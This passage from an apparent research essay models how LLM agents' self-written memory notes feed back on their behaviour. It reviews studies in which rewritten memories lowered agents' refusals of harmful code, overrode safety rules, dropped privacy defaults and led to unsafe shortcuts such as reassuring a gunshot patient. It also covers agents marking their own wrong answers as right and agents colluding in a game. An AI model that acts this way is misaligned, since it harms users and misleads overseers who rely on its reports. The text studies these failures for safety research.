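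If the model's training pulled it back towards a helpful base disposition, we would expect a ruthless character to acquire scruples. But the study has no agents without an assigned persona, so it can't separate this pull from the effects of the prompt, which sets the old self beside the new one, or of a desert story that invites moral language. It also doesn't test whether the revised agents acted differently.

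The agents score their own memories, so an agent that gives higher scores reaches the threshold sooner and rewrites its notes more often. The interval between rewrites therefore depends on the notes, which would break an assumption of the linear model. Triggering rewrites on a fixed schedule would be better for estimating retention.

### Correct experience, worse memory

Rewriting can also damage notes whose sources are entirely correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents performed tasks after repeatedly condensing their experience into written lessons. They did not measure values, but the agents they tested kept rewritten summaries as memory, as many agents do.

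In one test, GPT-5.4 worked on 19 puzzles, each of which asks for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. It had solved all 19 without memory. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its lessons after each. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The abstract and project page give 54% as the share it failed, but the detailed results give it as the share it solved.) Across ten repeats, the model solved 55.8% using lessons it had updated after each puzzle and 70.0% using lessons it had written in one pass from the same solutions.

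The starting figure of 100% is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues later widened the test to the 33 puzzles that the model had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Its average score on these without memory was 58.5%, or about 19 puzzles a run. If the original 19 are among the 33 and the model could always solve them, it would almost never have solved the other 14, yet it had to solve each of those at least half the time for them to be included. More likely, the 19 were the puzzles that one run happened to get right, and some of the fall would have occurred on a second attempt without memory. On the 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point loss from the score without memory is a fairer estimate of the damage, and it is still large.

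To find out which part of the update does the harm, the researchers limited what the model could do when updating its lessons, then tested the result on new puzzles.

| What the update could do | Accuracy after 400 examples |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
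| No lessons, only the raw solved examples | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%. The three middle rows appear to be single runs on 50 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. The 20-point gain from hiding the old lessons is harder to dismiss as noise. Hiding them removes one of the two ways old notes shape new ones, since the writer no longer sees the earlier text. OpenClaw's dreaming process also rewrites old entries in place.

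Accuracy also depended on the interval between updates. When the model had to update after every example, every eight examples or every 32, its accuracy after 400 examples was 43.2%, 47.8% and 59.0%, respectively. This fits the calculation in which a longer gap lets more evidence into each rewrite, but doesn't confirm it, because a larger batch means both fewer rewrites and more examples per rewrite. When the model could choose whether to consolidate, accuracy was lowest at the middle interval, at 39.8%. Hiding the old lessons stopped helping at a batch size of eight, perhaps because with fewer updates there was less error to carry forward and the old lessons helped the model place new material.

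In another comparison, an agent worked through 15 school science tasks, one after another, in a simulated laboratory called ScienceWorld. A "fresh" memory drew its lessons from the current task only, while a "cumulative" memory consolidated lessons from every task so far. The agent scored 203 points lower over the sequence with the cumulative memory. A judge model rated lessons in the cumulative memory as over-general at about five times the rate of those in the fresh memory, and as useless at about 20 times the rate. The comparison favors the fresh memory, which only had to cover the current task, so part of the gap comes from interference between tasks rather than damage from repeated rewriting.

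The most likely explanation for much of the harm is that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. According to one ScienceWorld entry, a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, which is true for boiling but wrong for freezing. Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows two versions of a lesson about recolouring the largest object in a grid. In the first, the quantity to compute is "max size". After 50 rewrites, it is the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute.

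Zhang suggests that specific details are the least predictable words in a summary and so the most likely to be lost at each pass, until the memory reflects the model's general idea of a good lesson. This resembles the chains of learners that converge to their prior. Zhang also argues that such a loop has no fixed point, which seems to conflict with that account, because a loop that drifts towards a prior should settle there. In one ScienceWorld run, the average test score was 7.45 after the first round of consolidation, −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth. Three scores from one run are weak evidence, but they look more like settling at a bad level than like a continuing decline.

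Dropping a note's conditions in a rewrite would change the gain of a loop that carries values. Suppose the email assistant notes "ask before booking flights over £500, after the December mix-up", and this makes it ask first in three more of the 40 dilemmas, a lean of 1. If the next rewrite keeps only "ask before booking", the assistant might ask first in nine more dilemmas, a lean of 3. A rewrite can also make the note too vague to have any effect, such as "use good judgement about bookings". The judge in the ScienceWorld experiment found both over-broad lessons and empty ones. It is unknown which kind dominates for values, and so whether rewriting amplifies a lean or erases it.

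A single over-broad entry can change an agent's behaviour substantially. In a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4-mini completed 7 of 50 purchases correctly when one of the eight lessons in its memory was to go on to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no limit on when to stop. After the researchers deleted only that lesson, the agent completed 14 correctly and turned pages less than half as often.

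Four newer models showed the same pattern when Zhang and colleagues gave them full control over their own memory. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Each peak is the best of several checkpoints on 50 puzzles, so some of the later decline is due to luck.

An automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with a collapsed memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, recovering part of the loss. The optimised prompt includes an instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflict with the model's own reasoning. In the map, this lowers w, the influence of notes on behaviour. If a similar instruction cut the email assistant's w from 0.6 to 0.3, the gain would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the fixed point from 0.5 to 0.09. The assistant would also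 make less use of correct notes.

Keeping the raw record and rebuilding the summary from it each time would preserve the conditions attached to a lesson. In the puzzle experiments, though, the raw record contained correct solutions from outside the loop, and an assistant's log of its own sessions isn't guaranteed to. If the assistant was already too cautious when it did the work, a summary rebuilt from the log will restore the details but will still be too cautious.

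## Feedback from outside the loop

When the email assistant's notes are already too cautious, correcting them requires information that they did not shape, such as a user's reply, a program's output, or an independent grader's score. This feedback steadies the loop, but it also pulls the notes toward whatever its source favours, which may differ from the agent's original values.

### Weight and target

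In the previous section, the outside evidence behind the feedback weight f supported the base disposition on average. Evidence can also favour something else. Let T be the target, the lean that a note would have if it followed that evidence alone. A new note then leans

(1 − f)(G·x + c + noise) + f·T.

The gain falls from G to (1 − f)G, and the fixed point becomes

x* = [(1 − f)c + f·T] / [1 − (1 − f)G].

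The table uses the running example, with G = 0.9, c = 0.05 and r = 0.2.

| Feedback weight f | Fixed point if T = 0 | Fixed point if T = 1 | Half-life in rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6 |

At f = 0.2, the notes settle at about 0.14 if the user's replies support the base disposition, and at about 0.86 if the user wants to be asked more often. The spread also falls, from 0.50 to 0.24, if the feedback doesn't vary from one rewrite to the next.

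The fixed point is a weighted average of T and 0.5, the value the loop would reach without outside feedback. The weight on T is f/[1 − (1 − f)G]. Feedback that determines a tenth of each note gets slightly more than half of the weight because it pushes the same way at every rewrite, so its effect accumulates in the notes as the writing bias does.

Feedback can also stop a runaway. The loop settles if (1 − f)G is below 1, so the feedback weight must be at least just under 5% for a gain of 1.05, and a third for a gain of 1.5. With a gain above 1, the notes still overshoot the target, because the assistant exaggerates what it learns from the user. At G = 1.05, f = 0.2 and T = 1, they settle at 1.5.

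A loop that settles may therefore have settled on someone else's preferences. Suppose the user is impatient and rewards the assistant for skipping confirmations, so that T = −2. With f = 0.2 and the original gain of 0.9, the notes settle at −1.29, about three times as fast as they would without feedback, and the assistant asks first in about two fewer dilemmas than it would with an empty memory. A developer can instead set the target near the original values by giving the assistant a fixed text at each rewrite, which works much like a reminder of the user's goal in a long conversation.

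### When the notes shape the feedback

The formula assumes that T stays constant, but people often adapt to what an assistant does. Suppose the target moves with the notes, so that T = h·x. The gain is then (1 − f)G + f·h. A user who goes along with the assistant, approving in every session and correcting nothing, has h = 1, which gives a gain of 0.92 at f = 0.2. The fixed point stays at exactly 0.5, and the half-life rises from 34 rewrites to 43.

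The notes can also keep an agent from seeing evidence that would correct them. An assistant that always asks first never learns that the user would have been happy for it to go ahead. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, observed a similar problem in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. After a change to the grid, an agent recorded that moving down led to a hole. A second change made the move safe again, but one version of the agent, whose notes kept only the latest outcome of each move, never moved down in 381 actions, so it never saw that the move was safe.

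That version succeeded in none of its 20 attempts after the second change, while an agent that retested doubtful notes succeeded in 15. Retesting takes extra moves, so Yin and Du also gave every method the same budget of 310 interactions after the first change. The retesting agent succeeded 31 times, and the best alternative, which periodically erased its notes, succeeded 18 times. These notes concern the layout of a grid, not values. The email assistant might do something similar by occasionally asking the user whether a question had been necessary.

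### Wrong answers that the agent marks as right

The fullest measurement of this kind of loop concerns task errors, not values. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that turns English questions into database queries, and tested it on the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar earlier questions, along with its answers and the grades it gave them. It then writes a query, grades it without seeing the correct answer, and stores the result. The researchers used the correct queries only to measure performance.

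Call a note trusted if the agent graded its answer as right. The state of this loop is p, the share of trusted notes that are in fact wrong. The map has four parameters:

- e0, the agent's error rate when none of its trusted notes are wrong;
- k, the coupling, which is how much the error rate rises as p goes from 0 to 1;
- L, the leniency, which is the chance that the agent grades a wrong answer as right;
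- S, the sensitivity, which is the chance that it grades a right answer as right.

The agent's error rate is e = e0 + k·p. Of its new answers, a fraction e·L are wrong but trusted, and a fraction (1 − e)·S are right and trusted. The share of wrong notes among the newly trusted ones is therefore

q(p) = eL / [eL + (1 − e)S].

At a fixed point q(p) = p. Substituting for e and multiplying out gives

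k(S − L)p² − [S − kL − e0(S − L)]p + e0·L = 0.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated e0 = 0.32, k = 0.38, L = 0.76 and S = 0.90. With these values, the equation is 0.0532p² − 0.5664p + 0.2432 = 0, and its only root between 0 and 1 is p = 0.45. They observed a share of 0.42. With no coupling (k = 0), the share would be 0.28.

The slope of the map at the fixed point, kLS/[S − e(S − L)]², is about 0.38 and acts as the gain. If the agent replaced its whole memory at each step, a deviation would shrink to 38% of its size each time. Starting from clean notes, p would run 0.28, 0.39, 0.43, 0.44 and approach 0.45. In the experiment the agent kept every note, so its memory is an endless log, and a deviation halves each time the log roughly triples in length. The loop multiplies the corruption by about 1/(1 − 0.38) = 1.6, as it does a writing bias in the linear model.

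### How much the match proves

The agreement between 0.45 and 0.42 is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because all four estimates come from the same experiment as the outcome they are meant to predict. The agent got 46% of the questions wrong, and with a leniency of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.90, that error rate alone implies that 42% of trusted notes are wrong. To match the outcome, the map only has to get the error rate about right, and a line fitted to the same data does so almost automatically.

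The figure of 0.28 is also a doubtful estimate of what would happen without the loop, because it assumes that the agent would then err on only 32% of questions. That 32% is the error rate on questions for which the agent happened to retrieve no wrong trusted notes, and those questions may have been easier. When Asadolahi and colleagues ran an agent with no memory, it erred on 47.6% of questions. If it had graded itself in the same way as the memory agent, about 43% of its trusted answers would have been wrong.

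Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by estimating the coupling separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions. The estimates were 0.32, 0.40 and 0.34, so the difficulty rating does not explain the coupling. Two questions about the same confusing database could still share a difficulty that the rating misses. When the researchers recalculated the coupling as if the agent had retrieved eight notes instead of four, without generating new answers, it rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The agent never saw the extra notes, so part of the association probably comes from similarity between questions rather than the notes' influence.

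An experiment that changed the grades gives better evidence that false grades matter. The researchers marked down notes whose queries failed a simple check, for example by crashing, returning nothing, or searching for a name that was not in the question. About 90% of these notes were wrong, against 46% of all notes. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, and both runs improved. The agent without memory scored 52.4%. False grades therefore lowered the agent's accuracy by at least a few points, but this doesn't show that the errors compounded by 1.6 times.

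### A gradual slide instead of a tipping point

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that above some critical coupling, the fixed point becomes unstable and the loop moves to p = 1, where every trusted note is wrong. They place the agent they measured in the stable regime. Raising k and keeping their other estimates fixed shows what would happen to a more impressionable agent.

| Coupling k | Settled share of wrong trusted notes | Slope at the fixed point |
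|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The settled share reaches 1 at k = 0.68, because an agent whose trusted notes are all wrong then has an error rate of 0.32 + 0.68 = 1. The slope at that point is kS/L, or about 0.81, so the fixed point stays stable. The memory gets steadily worse as the coupling rises, without a jump or a second basin.

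A stricter grader can produce a real threshold. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as right. With a leniency of 0.31 and the measured coupling of 0.38, a memory would settle at only 18% wrong. At a coupling of 0.75, though, a memory that starts less than 80% wrong would settle at 28% wrong, while one that starts above 80% would become entirely wrong. The lenient grader would make every memory entirely wrong at that coupling.

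### Graders that share the agent's mistakes

A developer could give the grading to another model, in the hope that it adds outside information. How much it adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose the developer moves each stored score a fraction α of the way toward the second grader's score, and the second grader repeats a fraction β of the agent's error. The fraction of the original error left is then

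1 − α(1 − β).

An agent that moves halfway toward an independent grader's judgment removes half of its error. If the grader repeats 80% of that error, the same move removes only a tenth of it, and that grader's own mistakes add new errors.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several second graders on 300 notes in which Haiku had answered factual questions. Of the 144 answers that Haiku had graded as right, only 15 were right. This implies a leniency of at least 45%, so these notes probably differ from the ones behind the 31% figure. They lowered the stored scores according to each grader and measured how well the scores then correlated with the truth. The correlation had been 0.22 before any correction.

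| Second grader | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Gain in the stored scores' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, told to be adversarial | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Grader that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

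The graders that relied on their own knowledge helped little, and the smallest made the scores worse. Stronger models tracked the truth somewhat better, but their errors still resembled Haiku's. This makes sense for obscure facts, because a model that doesn't know the answer can only judge whether it sounds plausible, as Haiku did. Some correlation between the errors is also expected because both are measured against the same correct answers. Graders that looked up evidence did far better, although for a factual question, looking up evidence is close to having an answer key.

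Adding more graders of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. When the three GPT models all agreed on a grade, they were right only 21% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges, so the panel gives about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

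In a memory loop, an assistant gives feedback too much weight if it treats judges who share errors as independent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the assistant's existing view counts as much as nine replies. If it counts the verdicts of nine judges as nine separate replies, the feedback weight f is 0.5. Because the judges share errors, their verdicts are worth only about 2.2 independent replies, so f should be about 2.2/(9 + 2.2), or 0.2. At f = 0.5, the judges' common opinion has 91% of the weight in the fixed point, so the assistant adopts most of any lean they share.

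Independent grading is even harder for values, because no database or reference work can settle whether the assistant should have asked first. Another model trained on similar data probably has a similar idea of caution, in which case its approval would have the same effect as that of the user who goes along with everything. None of these studies tested graders on drifting values, so this is an inference from their results on facts and other judging tasks.

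### Rewards for tool use and collusion

Some experiments have made behaviour safer by rewarding something other than safety. In the tool-use experiment by Han and colleagues on the alignment tipping process, described earlier, the rewards explain why the agents gave up the tool. Using it reduced the reward by 0.7 units, while reasoning without it reduced the reward by 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. An agent that could solve the easy problems unaided earned 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it, so the rewards correctly favoured not using it. On a hard problem, using the tool increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

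The agents applied the lesson from the easy problems to the hard ones. All four models used the tool less on hard problems after five easy ones than after none. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell least, from 58.6% to 47.1%. For the model whose tool use fell most, accuracy on the hard problems dropped from 59.2% to 45.2%. Each round added an easy problem to the history, but the agent's answers to the hard problems apparently never entered it. The results therefore show the effect of more experience with easy problems, but not whether giving up the tool on hard problems led the agent to give it up further.

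Their collusion game does contain a true loop, because the eight agents' choices determined the evidence that all of them saw in the next round. Colluders gained 20% if enough agents joined in and lost 20% if not, while the others kept what they had, so the group's own behaviour determined whether the feedback favoured colluding. In one run, where collusion needed four agents to succeed, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

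Training the model against collusion with reinforcement learning lowered the collusion rate at that threshold from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again over the three rounds. These percentages match 43 and 20 out of 56 choices, the number from one run of eight agents in each of the seven game environments. If each agent colluded independently with a probability of 0.357, at least four of the eight would collude in about 31% of groups. Chance in the first round could then decide which groups ended in collusion, and seven groups are too few to measure that effect.

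### Misevolution through memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report three experiments on memory, only one of which follows a loop over time. In the most striking result, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and distilled strategies from them. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, compared with 99.4% before it had any memory. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

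This is a large effect on behaviour that matters for safety, but the experiment measured it only before and after. The agent's responses to the harmful requests never went back into its memory. The experiment also had no comparison with neutral text of the same length, so some of the fall in refusals could come from having a long coding prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, which suggests that the influence of the notes, w, accounts for part of the change.

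In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. For example, a medical agent's past successes led it to reassure a patient with a gunshot wound and suggest deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took unsafe actions in more than 60% of the cases, and no model did so without the memories. Like the tool-setting experiment, this one tests only how agents respond to memories they read, not how they write them.

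In the remaining experiment, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations, stored its actions with the users' ratings, and retrieved them later. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten fixed queries. Its behaviour stayed steady until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

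The rating here is outside feedback, but it rewards the wrong behavior, because customers are pleased to get refunds they don't deserve. The jump could be a tipping point, in which one rewarded refund leads to more refunds and more high ratings. It could also be a one-time effect of one vivid memory that the agent retrieved for every later query. One run tested on ten queries is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the jump would probably come at a different time in another run.

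In *MemEvoBench* (2026), an agent starts with memories that the researchers wrote, answers related queries over three rounds, and stores each answer for later retrieval. In some tests, a simulated user also criticises safe answers that take extra time or money and praises risky shortcuts. Comparing the tests with and without this user would separate the effect of the agent's own notes from that of the biased feedback, though three rounds are too few to show where the loop settles.

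### SEABench

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that update themselves with copies that do not. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 task sequences has five ordinary tasks followed by five safety tests. During the ordinary tasks, the agent sees feedback on how well it completed the work and, depending on the sequence, may revise its instructions, memory or tools. The feedback therefore measures task completion but not safety.

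Self-updating raised the task completion rate as intended, from 35.7% to 47.2% over 720 safety tests that also contained work to complete. But the self-updating agents failed 316 of these tests on safety, while the copies that did not update failed none.

The copies' failure rate of zero results from how the test prompts were selected. An automated search rewrote the prompts and looked for versions on which the self-updating agent failed and its copy stayed safe. Across all 3,435 prompts it tried, the self-updating agents failed 32.2% of the time and the copies 24.3%. This gap of about 8 points is a fairer estimate than 44 against 0. The search favored prompts that widened the gap, so it could well be smaller on ordinary tasks.

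Failures were most common when the agents could revise their tools, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. The agents' updates suggest why the failures occurred. One agent built a tool that removed private details only on request, although removal had been the default. Revised instructions often contained a rule for all future tasks that overrode an earlier safety rule. Revised memories often omitted when a fact applied, and Zhang and colleagues found the same loss of conditions in repeatedly rewritten lessons.

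The experiment shows that a self-written change can carry over into a different situation and do harm there. It doesn't show that the harm grows, because the researchers switched off updating during the safety tests and never showed the agents their safety scores. The agents could revise their files several times during the ordinary tasks, which formed a short loop, but Das and colleagues measured safety only at the end of it, so they could estimate the size of the carry-over but not the gain.

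## Testing the loop by planting, disturbing and restoring notes

To measure the gain, an experimenter has to set the notes to a known lean and score what the agent writes next. The memory studies described so far either let the notes develop on their own or tested only how an agent reads them. An experimenter can also disturb a settled loop and track how it returns, or undo a single change and see how much of its effect remains. Because the weights are frozen, every trial can start from the same saved copy.

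### Planting notes of known lean

For the email assistant, the procedure has five steps.

1. Prepare several sets of notes that differ only in lean. Sets that recommend asking first in 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30 of the 40 dilemmas have leans of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
2. Load each set into many copies of the assistant, and probe some of the copies immediately.
3. Give the other copies an ordinary session with the same user requests, and let them write notes as usual.
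4. Collect the new notes from copies that had the same planted set, fill an empty memory with them to the original length, and probe again.
5. Plot both sets of probe readings against the planted lean.

The step 2 readings have a slope of w with respect to the planted lean, and the step 4 readings have a slope of w·G. In the running example, each unit of planted lean adds 1.8 dilemmas to the step 2 reading and 1.62 to the step 4 reading, so the gain is 1.62/1.8 = 0.9. Nobody has to judge how cautious the new notes sound, because both sets of notes are scored from the assistant's choices.

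The writing bias c is much harder to measure this way. With neutral notes planted, the step 4 reading would exceed 24 by only 0.09 of a dilemma, too little to detect with any practical number of probe runs. Long undisturbed runs, covered in the next section, measure c better because the loop multiplies the bias.

A gain measured directly may also be larger than the product w·g. In the model, notes affect later notes only through behaviour. An assistant that can see its old notes while writing can also copy their lean without having acted on it. If w·g is 0.9 and copying adds 0.2, the true gain is 1.1 and the loop is unstable, but an experimenter who estimated w and g separately would report 0.9. Hiding the planted notes from some copies during the writing step would show how much copying contributes. The effect could be large, since hiding old lessons from the writer raised accuracy by 20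 points in the puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Each regime produces a different pattern in the plot. The table shows the average lean of the new notes as a fraction of the maximum, using tanh(0.9x) for a loop that settles and tanh(1.5x) for one with two end states. Negative leans give the same values with the sign reversed.

| Planted lean | New notes if the loop settles | New notes with two end states | New notes in a random walk |
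|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A fixed point occurs where the new notes lean exactly as much as the planted ones, so the curve on the plot crosses the diagonal. The fixed point is stable if the curve is shallower than the diagonal there, barring strong over-correction, and unstable if it is steeper. With two end states, the curve crosses at 0 and at about ±0.86.

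Planting notes at only two leans can hide this. An experimenter who tried only −0.9 and 0.9 on the loop with two end states would measure an average slope of 0.97 and conclude that the loop settles slowly toward neutral, when in fact the slope near neutral is 1.5, so small leans grow.

### Notes that differ only in lean

Any text in the prompt can change how a model answers, so the planted sets of notes have to match in length and style. In Tallam's pilot, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 575 characters with its original self-description restored and the 50 technical notes in memory, against 1,580 for the control. The notes were short questions and answers, which apparently made the model brief, and a brief answer has less room for a question to the user. If the cautious notes were much longer than the bold ones, the probe results would reflect the notes' length as well as their caution or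 boldness.

An experimenter who writes planted notes while looking at the dilemmas could also overestimate w, because the notes may reuse words from the dilemmas. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested for a similar problem. The program that generated its memories could see the task and the tool's settings, so a memory might use the same word as a setting, such as "quick". The researchers therefore gave each scenario memories written for a different scenario with the same bias, and made sure that the two shared no key terms. The effect was 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

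The hardest property to match in a planted note is its apparent author. A note that reads like an order from the user probably influences the assistant more than its own remarks do, and the loop consists of its own remarks. The safest source of planted notes is therefore the assistant itself. The experimenter can run copies of the assistant through sessions with cautious and impatient users, save the notes the copies write, and sort them by probe score. Some notes will have extreme scores by chance, so the highest- and lowest-scoring notes need a second probe before use.

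The notes should also pass through the assistant's normal memory software. In the tool-drift study, three common memory frameworks often stored a preference as a general instruction and dropped the personal setting in which it arose.

### How far stored text moves behaviour

The tool-drift experiment is a good model for the reading half of the procedure. Its neutral memories matched the biased ones in structure, format, length and level of detail, and the researchers counted only the damage beyond what the neutral memories caused. This excess ranged from 0.33 to 0.78 across the eight models.

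These figures are not estimates of w, because the memories have no position on a scale of lean. They also describe a worst case, since an automated process revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 go as wrong as possible and kept the most successful attempt. The influence of stored text also depended on instructions. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones, its rate of worsened settings fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07.

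Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that read what they have written. The agents queried health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Each stored its past tasks with its own answers and, given a new task, retrieved the most similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this pattern experience-following.

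That correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks have similar correct answers, and the two running averages that Xiong and colleagues plotted could both rise simply because the memory was filling up. Their intervention on the driving agent is more convincing, because they kept the same retrieved examples and replaced only the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been hurting it. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew during the run.

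The driving agent succeeded in 32.5% of cases when it stored everything, 40.5% with a fixed memory of correct examples, and 50.9% when it added only paths that had passed a comparison with the correct answer. The growing gap suggests that errors fed back through the memory, but these results do not measure the loop's gain, and they concern driving errors rather than values.

### The missing measurement

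Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, come closest to studying the writing half of the loop. Their agents do tasks in simulated households, shops and laboratories, and some versions write general rules from records of earlier attempts. A faulty rule can shape an agent's actions, and the agent can then infer the same rule from the record of those actions, even after someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction and report an association between earlier and later rules.

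If rules pass on their errors, faulty rules should be associated with one another, but a confusing task could also produce two bad rules with no link between them. The researchers labelled rules as faulty according to how well later attempts went, and they accept that such labels don't show what a rule caused. They directly compared agents that stored written guidance with agents that used it for the current task and then discarded it. Discarding it led to better results in all four settings tested, with gains from 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks (54.7% against 26.7%). The comparison shows that stored guidance did harm, but it doesn't measure how much of one rule's error reappears in the next.

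No published study appears to have measured G for a value. The closest figure is the slope of 0.38 that follows from the estimates of Asadolahi and colleagues, and it describes wrong answers that an agent had marked as right. We don't know whether any real assistant's caution has a gain of 0.5, 0.9 or 1.1.

### Disturbing a settled loop

Disturbing the notes tests many steps of the map in a row, so it can reveal effects that planting a note, which tests only one step, would miss. For example, two memories with the same score may develop differently.

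1. Run many copies until their average probe score stops changing.
2. Fork each copy into three. Add strongly cautious notes to one fork, neutral notes of the same length to another, and nothing to the last.
3. Give all three forks the same user requests from then on, so that differences between users don't add to the gap.
4. Probe them on a fixed schedule for several half-lives.

Suppose the disturbance raises the notes' lean by 2, which is equivalent to 3.6 dilemmas on the probe. In the running example, the average gap between disturbed and neutral forks falls to 1.8 dilemmas after 34 rewrites and to 0.5 after 100. In a random walk, it stays at 3.6. With two end states, the gap closes after a small disturbance, but if the disturbance pushes the notes across the boundary between the basins, the gap grows until the forks reach opposite end states.

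The size of the disturbance is therefore worth varying. If the loop settles to a single end state, the shift that remains after several half-lives should be about zero at every size. If the loop wanders, the remaining shift should be proportional to the size of the disturbance. If there are two end states, it should jump from near zero to a large value at some threshold size, although noise will make the jump more gradual.

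Stopping too early is a common mistake, because after ten rewrites the gap in the settling loop is still 2.9 dilemmas, which is hard to distinguish from 3.6. Another mistake is to record only whether a fork ended up in a different category. In a random walk, a larger push makes a fork more likely to cross any given boundary, so the share of forks that cross it rises along an S-shaped curve, which looks like a threshold even though the loop has none.

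### Movement, net movement and lasting departure

Kaplanski ran 37 experiments on disturbed loops, mainly with GPT-4o-mini and with a replication on GPT-4.1-nano. The model read its own output for 30 steps, and at one step Kaplanski inserted a passage that seemed to belong in the text but steered it elsewhere. Kaplanski then grouped the final texts by their embeddings, so the results describe what the texts were about, not values.

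In the main experiments, the loop added each new text to a transcript and kept the last 12,000 characters. The inserted passages were 5 to 400 tokens long. Tokens are the chunks of text that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word.

| Measure | What counts | Result with the 12,000-character window |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The run ends in a different group from its undisturbed twin | 50% at about 40 tokens, levelling off near 67% |
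| Net movement | Movement minus the stochastic floor of about 35% | At most about 32 points, at 400 tokens |
| Lasting departure | The run leaves its group when disturbed and is outside it at the end | About 36% at 400 tokens |
| Lasting arrival | The run is also still in the group it first moved to | About 16% at all sizes |

The figure of 40 tokens, about two sentences, is less alarming than it sounds, because 35% of undisturbed pairs already differed and the passage had to add only 15 points to reach half. But subtracting that 35% floor can understate the effect. If the passage diverted a share q of the pairs that would otherwise have agreed, movement would be 0.35 + 0.65q. A movement of 67% would then put q at about a half, whereas subtraction gives only 32%.

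The floor doesn't show that a loop has several basins either. The loop in the running example has only one fixed point, but about 16% of settled copies are below the base disposition at any moment, so two settled copies are on opposite sides of it 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 = 27% of the time. The floor also depends on how finely the researcher divides the outcomes, because merging two groups can only lower the rate at which pairs disagree.

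*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) uses a similar idea to check whether an agent stays the same when its developer replaces the underlying model. A difference counts as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one unchanged setup. This guards against false alarms, but the test can miss a small shift however many times it is repeated. If single runs vary by 3 dilemmas, a shift of 1 dilemma will nearly always fall inside that range, though comparing averages over many copies would reveal it.

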